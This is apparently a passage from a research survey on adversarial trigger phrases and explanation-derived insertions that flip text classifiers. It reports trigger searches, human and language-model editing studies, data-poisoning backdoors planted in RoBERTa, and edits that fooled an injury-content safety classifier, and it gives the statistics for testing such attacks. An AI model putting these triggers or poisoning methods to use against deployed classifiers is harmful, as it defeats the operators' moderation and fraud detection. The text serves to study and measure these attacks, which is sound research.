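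Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the word-by-word search but restricted it to grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability. The search found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0 to 8.6 percent. Choosing the best of a random sample of triggers lowered it almost as far, to 11.3 percent, with "pointless sooooo lifeless". Gradients may have mattered so little in this comparison because the method allowed sentiment words, and the vocabulary contains so many negative ones that random sampling soon finds some. Both figures come from development data, the same kind of data the attack used to choose its triggers.

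In fact-checking, a trigger can easily reverse a claim's meaning. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) added a second loss to the search, from a model that judges whether the altered claim still follows from the original. GPT-2 then wrote new claims containing the triggers. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which reprints the study, gives the example of "none", a common trigger for making a supported claim look refuted, which often does make the claim false. The fact checker performed 23.8 percent worse on the new claims than on the original ones, but some of that drop may come from GPT-2's writing rather than the triggers.

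### Searching without data

The searches above need texts to test triggers on. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, generated artificial ones from the model. Their method starts with "the the the" and applies the replacement rule until the model is highly confident that the text belongs to a given class. They call the result a class impression. One impression of a positive review begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". The method then searches for a trigger that changes the model's labels for these texts.

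Triggers found using 300 impressions, which are artificial texts, were almost as strong as those found using 900 real film reviews. The trigger from the artificial texts was "useless endurance useless" and the one from the real reviews was "worthless endurance useless". Each cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6 to 9.6 percent. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3 to 8.1 percent with the artificial texts and to 7.9 percent with the real ones. Singla and colleagues said they had removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but "useless" and "worthless" are plainly negative, so the results on positive reviews partly reflect a change in meaning.

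The method was less effective against paraphrase detection. Its triggers lowered the accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, from 95 to 45 percent on paraphrases and from 80.9 to 61.6 percent on pairs that weren't paraphrases. These figures don't match the paper's text, which gives both drops as more than 70 percent.

Singla and colleagues motivate the method by pointing to commercial services that return scores and keep their training data private. But both stages use gradients, which such a service doesn't provide, so the attack would depend on transfer from another model. The review triggers transferred to an ELMo model trained on the same dataset, lowering its accuracy from about 86 percent to 32 and 35 percent. Some newer searches don't use gradients, such as the black-box search for universal suffixes in *FlipJev* (2026).

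### Searched and listed words on the same model

A class impression is also a kind of global explanation, since it shows what the model associates with a class. Singla and colleagues took the first word of each impression and added the most promising ones to the start of real sentence pairs from other classes. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to comparing phrases derived from explanations with phrases found by search, although the impressions come from a gradient search.

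Other studies took their lists from the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI),

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is high when a word $w$ occurs with a class $c$ more often than chance would predict. For contradiction, "nobody" ranked first in all of SNLI, and nearly all the other trigger words for that class ranked in the top 3 percent. People wrote the SNLI hypotheses to order, and "nobody" was evidently a convenient way to contradict a premise. The search had largely rediscovered a regularity in the dataset.

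In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. They split 100 contracts into separate groups for training, search and testing, so no contract used in the search appeared in the final test. This is a stricter test than splitting by clause, because clauses from the same contract share wording. They inserted eight words at the beginning, middle or end of each unfair clause. They took one list of words from PMI and another from local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by $p(w,c)$ to favour common words.

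The table shows the remaining accuracy, in percent, with the strongest phrase or word from each method inserted. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The rows come from different models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Texts and study | No phrase | Search | List | Source of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0 | 8.6 | 38.1 | Frequent words in negative reviews |
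| Unfair clauses, Xu, Broda and colleagues | 80.1 | 12.8 | About 60 | LMI |
| Entailed pairs, Wallace and colleagues | 89.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | PMI |
| Neutral pairs, Singla and colleagues | 88 | 12 | 9 | Class impressions |
| Contradictory pairs, Singla and colleagues | 79 | 64 | 65 | Class impressions |

Direct search found much better phrases than the explanation did on reviews and contracts. But the explanation for reviews was a crude list of three words, "bad", "much" and "characters", of which only "bad" is negative. An attribution method would probably have ranked the other two much lower.

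On sentence pairs, the lists did about as well as the search. "Snakes", taken from an impression of contradiction, lowered accuracy on neutral pairs slightly more than "spacecraft", the best word from the search. This may be partly because both methods had to find only a single word, so the search could not combine words that work well together.

Words with strong associations in the data can still make weak triggers. On the contracts, the PMI list lowered accuracy only to about 76 percent. It contained words such as "berlin" and "android", which PMI can rank highly even if they occur in only a few clauses. In the question-answering test of Wallace and colleagues, inserting text found by the search made the model answer "new york" to 46.7 percent of "where" questions. The best of 20 phrases built from words with high PMI reached 19.9 percent, only slightly more than the 16.9 percent from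 inserting "new york" alone.

### What the phrases reveal, and what they cost

The search can find weaknesses that a list based on the training data would miss. Many of the triggers for the contract classifier use courtroom language, such as "witness should testify", which alone lowered accuracy from 80.1 to 58.4 percent. These words are probably rare in terms-of-service contracts. The LMI list, by contrast, consists of ordinary contract words such as "payment", "license" and "rights". The classifier was a version of BERT trained on legal text before it was trained on these contracts, and it may have learned its response to courtroom language during that earlier training.

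But a trigger alone doesn't show why it works. Wallace and colleagues needed the PMI analysis to connect "nobody" with how people had written SNLI, and "zoning tapping fiennes" is still hard to explain. A word list at least suggests that the model treats certain words as evidence for a class, and inserting those words can test this. Class impressions do this well for film reviews, but for sentence pairs they produce hypotheses such as "civilization va physical supersonic prohibits biathlon", which are as hard to interpret as the triggers.

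Listed words can also be less conspicuous than searched ones. Xu, Broda and colleagues asked 19 people to find the altered sentence among four. The eight LMI words were harder to spot than a trigger of the same length found by unrestricted search, but easier to spot than one from a search that excluded word fragments. Excluding fragments weakened the attack only slightly. With eight words at the beginning of a clause, the classifier's accuracy was 13.9 percent with the restriction and 12.8 percent without it.

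Searching is quick for anyone who has the model. Song and colleagues needed about 2 minutes on one graphics processor to find a trigger for film reviews and 27 minutes for SNLI. LIME and occlusion need only queries to the model. A PMI or LMI list requires no access to the model, only its training texts or similar ones. An attacker who has only a published list of cue words can use it without querying the model, but cannot check beforehand whether the words work.

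### The missing test with equal budgets

None of these studies compared an explanation method with a search for finding a universal phrase on the same model with the same number of queries. The nearest comparison is of synonym replacement in single texts. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT and an older recurrent network, keeping the permitted replacements the same across attacks. Some attacks first ranked the words by importance, using occlusion or gradients, then replaced them in that order. Others skipped the ranking and tried replacements throughout the text at every step.

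Without a query limit, the full search worked best, but it needed many queries on long texts. The table shows results on BERT with one set of synonyms. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Method | Yelp reviews, success (queries) | Short film reviews, success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% (279) | 48.8% (49) |
| Order set by occlusion | 91.9% (364) | 53.6% (59) |
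| Beam search, 8 versions kept | 95.6% (19,810) | 81.2% (632) |

Yoo and colleagues then capped the number of queries per text. On both kinds of review, the ranked attacks did better at small budgets, but the full searches overtook them at larger ones. At the smallest budgets, even random order beat occlusion, which first uses one query per word. On SNLI's short sentences, these initial queries were not worth making, and other methods used their queries more efficiently.

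These results may not carry over to inserted phrases. Yoo and colleagues used the explanation only to choose which word to replace first. An attacker building a universal phrase has to get the words themselves from the explanation, but has to do this only once.

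## Which explanations help people change the score of new texts?

Programs did most of the editing in the attacks described so far. Arora and colleagues instead had people edit reviews, and tested how well they could change the classifier's label once the explanations were removed. People who had seen a list of the classifier's strongest cue words flipped its label on new reviews about two and a half times as often as people who had seen no explanation. Highlights from LIME or integrated gradients, which mark the important words in one review at a time, did not reliably help.

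### Training with explanations, testing without them

The task was to mislead a classifier that separates genuine hotel reviews from fakes. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) describes the dataset, which has 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake reviews of the same hotels that crowdworkers wrote by imagining a stay. Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers on it. BERT classified 89.8 percent of test reviews correctly, and logistic regression, a linear model, classified 87.8 percent correctly.

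The study randomly divided 173 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk into seven groups of about 25. Two were control groups, one for each classifier, and saw no explanations. A third group worked on the logistic model and saw the words of each review highlighted according to their weights. The other four worked on BERT. One saw highlights from LIME, one saw highlights from integrated gradients, and two saw highlights from the linear student that imitates BERT. One of these last two groups also saw the student's 20 strongest words for each class.

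The student's highlights look like LIME's, but the student gives each word the same coefficient in every review, while LIME can count the same word towards "fake" in one review and "genuine" in another.

Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label, then saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the confidence and, if possible, flip the label. Explanations appeared only during training, but the confidence updated as people typed during both training and testing, so the control groups could also learn by trial and error. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average.

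Arora and colleagues required edits to preserve the experience described. To enforce this, they discarded submissions that deleted half of the original words or rewrote nearly everything, then inspected the rest. Edits could insert, delete or replace words, so the results do not isolate the effect of inserted words.

All participants saw the same training reviews. For the test, Arora and colleagues split them into five cohorts, each with its own ten reviews, and analysed the results with a mixed-effects model:

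$$y=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{explanation}}+\alpha_{\text{cohort}} .$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, such as the share of labels flipped, and $\beta_{\text{explanation}}$ is the difference between a group that saw an explanation and its control group. The term $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ allows for some cohorts having had easier reviews than others.

### What people could still do afterwards

The table shows the percentage of reviews whose label participants flipped, and the average fall in the classifier's confidence in percentage points.

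| Classifier and explanation | Flipped, training | Flipped, test | Confidence fall, training | Confidence fall, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, none | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic, its own weights | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's highlights | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
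| BERT, student's highlights and cue list | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

With 25 people and ten test reviews each, a flip rate of 31.6 percent is about 79 flips in 250 attempts, compared with 31 flips in the control group. In the mixed-effects model, the highlights and cue list raised the flip rate by an estimated 18.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6) and increased the fall in confidence by 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9).

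Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were on the screen, but almost not at all in the test. LIME did not help in either phase. Its test result was lower than the control group's, though that difference could easily be chance. Participants did use the LIME highlights. The first word they replaced in a review came from the most strongly highlighted fifth in 67 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for integrated gradients and 47 percent for the student's highlights. However, their edits to those words lowered the classifier's confidence less.

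The evidence for two smaller gains is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports the logistic group's extra 3.0-point fall in confidence as significant at 0.05, but the table of effects marks it as significant only at 0.1 and gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The table is probably right, since that interval includes zero. The text also says that the student's highlights alone helped in the test, but those gains are significant only at 0.1, and their intervals include zero.

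No explanation made people better at guessing the classifier's label. Every group guessed correctly between 53 and 61 percent of the time, not much better than chance. This is compatible with the editing results, because predicting even a linear classifier's label requires adding up the evidence from every word, while lowering its confidence takes only a few words that count against that label.

### Why a list may carry over better than highlights

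Someone who sees only local highlights has to infer general rules from 20 reviews, and LIME may give the same word different signs in different reviews. That could explain why the student model's stable coefficients seemed to help more. But the logistic group also saw stable weights, the exact weights of the model under attack. This group flipped 36.7 percent of labels while the weights were visible, then did hardly better than the control group once they were hidden. Evidently, a global explanation can be true of every review and still not help people much after it is removed.

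The cue list puts the 40 strongest words in one place and repeats them with every training review, which makes them easier to remember. Unlike highlights, it also gives people words to insert. Adding the list to the student's highlights increased the average fall in confidence from 14.9 to 23.6 points, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

No group saw the list without the highlights, or a list of 40 hotel-related words chosen without the student. Any list might help people who have run out of ideas, especially when they can watch the confidence change as they try each word. About 18 percent of insertions in the test phase contained a cue word, but Arora and colleagues do not say how often the control group happened to insert the same words. Participants worked online, so some may have written the list down. That would matter for a study of learning but not for security, because users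 who copied the list could keep using it after an operator stopped showing explanations.

Lai and colleagues used the same reviews to study in more detail what people remember. They interviewed 16 engineering students who had trained with written guidelines, highlighted examples or both. All eight who had seen guidelines (for example, that fake reviews contain more superlatives) remembered a couple and applied them to new reviews. Of the 12 who had seen highlighted examples, seven resorted to memorising words such as "Chicago", and all 12 were confused about why the highlighted words indicated one label or the other.

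However, guidelines were no more useful than examples in their larger experiment, in which 480 people judged for themselves whether reviews were fake. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time after any kind of training, with no significant differences between the kinds. This does not contradict Arora and colleagues, because detecting fake reviews is a different task from steering a classifier, and a guideline about superlatives is vaguer than a list of words. It does show that people can remember an explanation without gaining more from it than from examples.

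Simple explanations also worked better in their other experiments. Highlights from a linear classifier helped people more than highlights from BERT, although BERT was the more accurate model (90.9 percent against 86.3). Highlights that showed which label each word supported raised people's accuracy above 70 percent while they were visible, whereas single-colour highlights gave no significant improvement. This fits the earlier finding in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) that single-colour highlights helped only slightly.

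### How far the result reaches

The five cohorts had ten test reviews each, so the study used at most 50 different test reviews. The mixed-effects model has a term for the cohort but none for the individual participant or review. If the analysis treated one person's ten attempts as independent, its intervals are too narrow. The gain from the cue list is large enough that it would probably remain under a stricter analysis, but the borderline results might not.

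Fake hotel reviews may also be an unusually easy case for this kind of editing. According to Lai and colleagues, "Chicago" is a sign of a fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. An editor can add or remove such a word without changing the experience described. In film reviews, many of the strongest cues are words of praise or blame, so an editor who had to preserve the reviewer's opinion could add or remove far fewer of them. A linear student would also be a poor guide to tasks such as comparing two sentences, where the label depends on how words relate to each other.

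The published averages combine fake reviews that passed as genuine with genuine reviews that the classifier came to label as fake. A seller of fake reviews cares only about the first kind, and one kind may be easier to produce than the other.

Another experiment with human editors combined an explanation with direct search, so it does not show whether the explanation itself helped. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to write story continuations in which someone gets hurt but which a classifier would rate as safe. Their tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients and offered words to insert or substitute, ranked by how far each one lowered the score. With the tool, the average time per success fell from 20 minutes to 13. The ranked suggestions alone could account for that, since contractors could see which edits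 would lower the score before trying them.

### Copy-and-paste tests

Researchers also use insertion to check whether an explanation is right. They paste a feature that supposedly pushes a model towards some class into an unrelated input and see whether the prediction changes as expected. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did this with images in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They generated artificial patches that made a classifier mistake bees for flies, and noticed that the patches contained coloured circles. If the circles caused the mistake, a natural object with coloured circles should cause it too, so they pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55 percent confidence in "bee" to 97 percent in "fly".

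Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did the same with language. Their model labels SNLI's sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For each neuron in its last hidden layer, they searched for a logical formula about the words in the two sentences that best matched the pairs on which the neuron was active. They scored a formula $L$ against the set $M$ of those pairs by

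$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. One neuron scored 0.465 with a formula that mainly required "nobody" in the hypothesis, and its connections to the output favoured contradiction.

This suggests a way to edit the hypothesis. The model correctly predicted that a premise about three women preparing a meal entailed "The ladies are cooking". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted a contradiction. In another pair, placing a group of women "near a couch" had the same effect, which they expected because one neuron responds to words for furniture and being indoors.

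These edits are not insertion attacks as defined here, because they change the true label. The premise doesn't say whether anyone else is cooking, so the new pair is neutral. The model correctly stops predicting "entailment", but it predicts "contradiction" instead of "neutral". In the paper's other two language examples, the edit changes the true label while the prediction stays the same. Mu and Andreas made all four examples by hand and give no success rate, so the examples show that a neuron's explanation can suggest a working edit, but not how often it does.

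A larger test is needed to show how reliable such edits are. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search for images. The program compared 265,457 natural images with artificial patches that fooled the classifier, and kept those that produced the most similar activity inside the network. It then tried the best 300 and selected ten for each pair of classes. When the classifier already tended to confuse the two classes, 6.9 percent of the selected images worked on at least half of the pictures they were pasted into. Pieces cut from real pictures of the target class did better, at 10.4 percent. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one selected image in 1,000 worked that often.

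The comparison with real pieces of the target is a demanding test, because a picture that contains part of a fly could arguably be labeled "fly". The equivalent in text would be comparing "captivating" with "I loved this film". The researchers suggested a version for text that would search a collection of natural phrases in the same way, but did not test one.

### Language models as editors

Language models can now do the editing themselves, which makes controls much cheaper to run. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model rewrote texts to make BERT assign a chosen label. After each failure, it received a hint and tried again. Some hints named the words that an attribution method rated most important to BERT. The comparison conditions were no hint, random words and BERT's confidence. The table shows the percentage of labels flipped when the editor was OLMo2, a model with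 7 billion parameters. The last column is the plain average of the others.

| Hint | Film reviews | News | Sentence pairs, premise edited | Sentence pairs, hypothesis edited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| LIME | 96.8 | 73.0 | 55.8 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| SHAP | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
| AttnLRP | 97.8 | 76.8 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
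| Gradient × input | 97.6 | 77.3 | 62.4 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| BERT's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 80.9 |

On average, random words worked better than words chosen by any of the four attribution methods. Naming the least important words was only about one percentage point worse than naming the most important ones, and for LIME and SHAP it was slightly better. The researchers suggest that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of focusing on the words in the hint. If so, the explanations fail here for a different reason than in the hotel experiment, where people edited the words that LIME highlighted.

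These edits are also allowed to change the meaning. An edit that makes a negative film review truly positive counts as a success, so the flip rates measure how well a language model can change BERT's output rather than how well it can fool BERT. As recently as 2024, McAleese and Keane's *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* found that language models wrote natural edits but often failed to change BERT's output.

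*FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, cannot show whether knowing BERT's important words helps an editor change BERT's score, although the benefit it found from attributions seems larger. The language model Qwen2.5-72B received worked examples and the words that mattered most to BERT, but the flip rate measured changes in Qwen's own classification of the text, not BERT's. Leaving out the important words reduced the flip rate on news from 77 to 41.5 percent when the words came from gradients, but by only 2 to 4.5 points when they came from the other three methods.

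None of these studies gave a language model a list like the one that worked well for people. Doing so would be a cheap way to repeat the hotel experiment on other tasks, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a reason for caution in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where they asked language models to predict a classifier's labels with and without explanations. On several datasets, the models matched more than 70 percent of the classifier's predictions when given only a task description and the class names. Half of the classifier's predictions in these tests were wrong, so a model that always gave the correct label would have matched only 50 percent. The language models apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier even without explanations.

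Explanations then added little for three of the four language models and made the fourth worse. Descriptions of general concepts gave the clearest gains, ahead of word attributions, which agrees in direction with the hotel experiment. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", revealing which class each label stood for helped more than any of the explanations. A language model given the hotel cue list might likewise succeed mainly because of what it learned about fake reviews in training. Testing it would therefore require the same no-explanation control used for the human participants, plus a control with a list of random words.

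## How can we tell whether a score change will recur on unseen inputs?

A test can only show that a score change recurs across the things it varied. If a phrase works on a thousand new film reviews, it will probably work on the next one, but that is little evidence that a different phrase would work, or that the same phrase would work on hotel reviews or another classifier. The test also has to rule out three other explanations for the score change: luck, the effect of inserting any words at all, and a change in the text's true label.

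### Four different claims

Suppose an explanation of a film-review classifier lists "captivating", "riveting" and "heartfelt" as its strongest positive cues, and adding "captivating" raises the scores of 20 negative reviews. An attacker could then make any of four claims.

| Claim | What the test has to change |
|---|---|
| The same phrase works on new texts | The reviews |
| New phrases written from the same explanation work | The reviews and the phrases |
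| The effect survives a change of dataset | The source of the texts, such as book reviews instead of film reviews |
| The effect survives a change of model | The classifier |

A phrase can pass one of these tests and fail another. The XAI-Attack words, for example, fooled other models, but those models had all learned from the same training data. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell why a phrase fails. If it fails on another company's classifier for book reviews, the cause could be the books or the classifier.

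The second claim depends on how stable the explanation is. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, searched for small edits that change a LIME explanation but not the classifier's label. In one text, a dog owner mentions playing tennis, and LIME gave "tennis" a weight of 0.04, the seventh highest. Changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" raised the weight to 3.04, the highest. Typical edits will change the explanation less, since the search looked for harmful ones, but LIME can give noticeably different results even for the same text when its random sampling changes. An attacker can check for this instability by recomputing the list on a second set of texts and keeping the words that appear both times.

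The overlap between two word lists depends on how one measures it. Burger and colleagues compared the explanatory word lists for a text about heartburn before and after two words in the text changed. The similarity was 0.10 on a measure that counts the positions where both lists have the same word, and 0.90 on one that compares the words' weights regardless of position. The second measure is more useful here because an attacker needs the same strong words to reappear, but not in the same order.

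### Testing unseen words and paraphrases

In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) measured some of these kinds of success separately. They used poisoned models, so their success rates don't apply to ordinary classifiers, but their experimental design does. They added a sentence calling someone "a powerful actor" to some of the training reviews, which they labelled negative. They then added the sentence to positive test reviews and counted how many the classifier labelled negative. In a second test, they replaced "powerful" with "robust", which they had not used in the sentence added during training. In a third, they added the original sentence and then had a language model paraphrase the whole review.

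The table shows the percentage of positive reviews that RoBERTa labelled negative on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Training reviews poisoned | Same word | Unseen word | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 3% | 100 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 100 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 69.7 | 7.3 |
| 15% | 100 | 100 | 42.4 |

The five models had not all learned the same thing, but the first test alone would not have revealed this. Their results on the unseen word differ, with no clear pattern as the amount of poison increases. Each row describes a separately trained model, so the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. A claim about RoBERTa in general would need several training runs for each row.

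Nearly all the reported rates for the first two tests are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the researchers used 33 test reviews. With a sample that small, even 33 successes out of 33 are compatible with a true rate of 89 percent.

The unseen-word test is also easier than it sounds, because the rest of the planted sentence stays the same. In another experiment, Yavuz and Gursoy planted "strong" and then replaced it with words increasingly distant in meaning, from "stronger" to "magnetic". BERT labelled every review negative each time. It may have learned to respond to "He is a … actor" rather than to praise for an actor's strength. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would help to settle this, and so would testing an unpoisoned model on reviews with the same planted sentences.

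The paraphrase test has a similar problem. The paraphraser may remove the planted sentence, and if the attack then fails, that doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence. Paraphrasing may also make a positive review look negative without any planted sentence. To separate these effects, one could paraphrase the same reviews without the planted sentence, and check how many paraphrases of the reviews that included it still contain it.

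### Three sets of texts

A sound test of an explanation-derived phrase needs three separate sets of texts. The attacker computes explanations and collects candidate phrases on the *discovery* texts, then uses the *selection* texts to choose which phrase to keep, where to insert it and which template to put it in. The attacker measures the score change on the *test* texts only after making all of these choices.

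Using different texts for discovery and selection protects against words that matter only in the discovery texts. If those texts include several glowing reviews of one film, for example, the explanation may list the director's name as a positive cue. Testing the selected phrase on a third set of texts protects against choosing one that did well in selection only by chance. If the phrase fails this test and the attacker rewrites the template, the old test texts have become selection texts, so the new template needs to be tested on new texts.

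None of the three sets should contain texts from the classifier's training data, because the classifier may be unusually confident about texts it was trained on. Related texts should also stay in the same set. If reviews of one film appear in both the discovery and test sets, a phrase about its plot could pass the test even if it is useless for every other film.

Splitting the texts is enough only for the first claim. For the second, the attacker must also set aside some of the explanation's words, turn them into phrases by a rule fixed in advance, and report the results for every phrase, including those that look weak. For the third and fourth claims, the attacker must build and choose the phrases without using the new dataset or model. Few of the studies described so far repeat a finding on fresh data in this way, though UNMASK has a replication step.

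### Why the best phrase disappoints

Suppose an attacker tries 200 phrases on 20 texts each. All the phrases are useless: each raises some scores and lowers others, with an average of zero over all possible texts. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.10 between texts, the average over 20 texts has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.022 .$$

The largest of 200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The best phrase will therefore appear to raise the score by about 2.75 × 0.022, or 0.06, even though its expected shift on new texts is zero.

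An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. For this phrase it would run from about 0.02 to 0.11, which excludes zero, but the formula is valid only if the attacker chose the phrase before seeing the data. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent error rate among the 200 phrases. The best phrase would then need an average shift of about 0.08 to count as significant. A simpler remedy is to test the phrase on 200 new texts, where a useless phrase will usually have an average shift within 0.014 of zero.

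Trying more phrases increases the bias only slowly. The best of 10,000 useless phrases would appear to shift the score by about 0.09. Trying each phrase on more texts reduces the bias much more than trying fewer phrases does. With 2,000 texts per phrase, the best of 200 useless phrases would appear to shift the score by only 0.006.

Even phrases that really work tend to shift scores less on new texts than in the trial used to select them. Suppose the true average shifts of the 200 phrases also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.03 around zero. The best phrase in a trial on 20 texts will then show an average shift of about 0.10 in that trial and about 0.07 on new texts.

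The same bias can reverse a ranking of attacks. When testing whether language models resist harmful requests, researchers often count an attack as successful if an automatic judge flags any one of many outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which the attack that ranked first by this standard ranked last after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

### Which texts count

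A success rate depends on its denominator. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 negative reviews. An attacker's template fits 450 of these 900, and adding it changes the classifier's label for 180. The success rate is 40 percent of the reviews the attacker altered, 20 percent of the correctly labelled reviews and 18 percent of all the reviews. The 40 percent figure is misleading if the attacker needs to be able to alter any given review. To avoid this, researchers can define the eligible texts before the attack and count any they can't alter as failures.

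A weak classifier can have a lower attack success rate than a better one, because it may label only the easy texts correctly, and these are also the hardest to push across the threshold. Comparing the two classifiers on the texts that both label correctly avoids this problem.

### What control phrases add

Suppose an explanation-derived phrase changes the labels of 30 percent of eligible texts, and a control phrase of the same length in the same position changes 12 percent. The explanation then accounts for at most 18 percentage points of the success rate. The other 12 points matter for measuring how often the attack works, but they are not evidence that the explanation identified anything.

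Comparing the attack with random words of similar frequency shows whether the explanation helps at all in choosing words. Comparing it with words that any person would associate with the target label shows whether the explanation helps more than common sense. Filling the template with neutral words shows how much of the effect comes from the template. Each of these controls should include many phrases, since a single phrase may be unusually strong or weak.

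Control phrases must go through the same selection as the explanation-derived phrases, because otherwise even a worthless explanation will seem to help. If the attacker reports the best of 200 explanation-derived phrases, it should be compared with the best of 200 random phrases, chosen on the same selection texts.

Both phrases should go into the same texts, because texts differ greatly in how easily their labels change. Suppose there are 200 eligible texts, with these results:

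| | Control changes the label | Control doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation-derived phrase changes the label** | 18 | 42 |
| **Explanation-derived phrase doesn't** | 6 | 134 |

McNemar's test uses only the 48 texts that one phrase flips and the other doesn't. The 18 texts that both flip and the 134 that neither flips don't show which phrase is more effective. If the phrases were equally effective, the 48 should split about evenly, and a split of 42 to 6 would be very unlikely. The 95 percent interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 12 to 24 points. Treating the two results as coming from different texts would widen it to between 10 and 26.

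### How measures of success disagree

The next table shows three invented phrases, each added to the same four texts. The first four rows give the score for the target label, and the other rows compare the phrases.

| | Before | Phrase A | Phrase B | Phrase C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Text 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Text 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
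| Text 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mean score shift | | 0.09 | **0.19** | 0.12 |
| Mean log-odds shift | | 0.42 | 0.98 | **1.80** |
| Texts above 0.5 | 0 | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Texts above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |

Phrase A has the highest flip rate at the usual threshold of 0.5 because two texts already scored close to it. Phrase B has the largest mean score shift, though it affects only one text. It is also the only phrase that would succeed on a website that automatically publishes posts with scores above 0.8. Phrase C has the largest mean log-odds shift but changes no labels. Most of its lead comes from text 1, whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.20, a shift of 5.5 in log-odds.

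The log-odds shift is useful for comparing how strongly two phrases change the classifier's score, especially when the median is also reported, so that one extreme text can't determine the result. The attack's success rate at the operator's actual threshold is more relevant for judging the practical danger.

The worst case for the operator is an attacker who can try all three phrases on every text. This attacker can push three of the four texts above 0.5, more than any one phrase does. That result needs to be compared with control phrases given the same number of attempts. If each of 20 useless phrases flips a random 5 percent of texts, independently of the others, an attacker who tries all 20 will flip about 64 percent of texts.

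Combining several measures into one number can hide such differences. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes the BODEGA score, used in a competition for attacks on misinformation classifiers. For each text, the score multiplies success (0 or 1) by two estimates of similarity to the original, one for meaning and one for spelling. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports two attacks on a BERT propaganda detector that each scored 0.2307. The first changed 34.6 percent of the labels, while the second changed 38.7 percent but altered more of the spelling. The difference in changed labels would matter to an operator worried about missed propaganda.

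### Many attempts, few phrases

Adding five phrases to each of 400 texts gives 2,000 score shifts, but they are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. A strong phrase tends to work on many texts, and an easily swayed text tends to respond to many phrases. A simple model of the shift for phrase $t$ and text $x$ is

$$\Delta_{tx}=\mu+a_t+b_x+e_{tx},$$

where $\mu$ is the average shift, $a_t$ is how much stronger than average the phrase is, $b_x$ is how much more easily swayed the text is, and $e_{tx}$ is whatever remains. With $T$ phrases and $N$ texts, the standard error of the estimated average is

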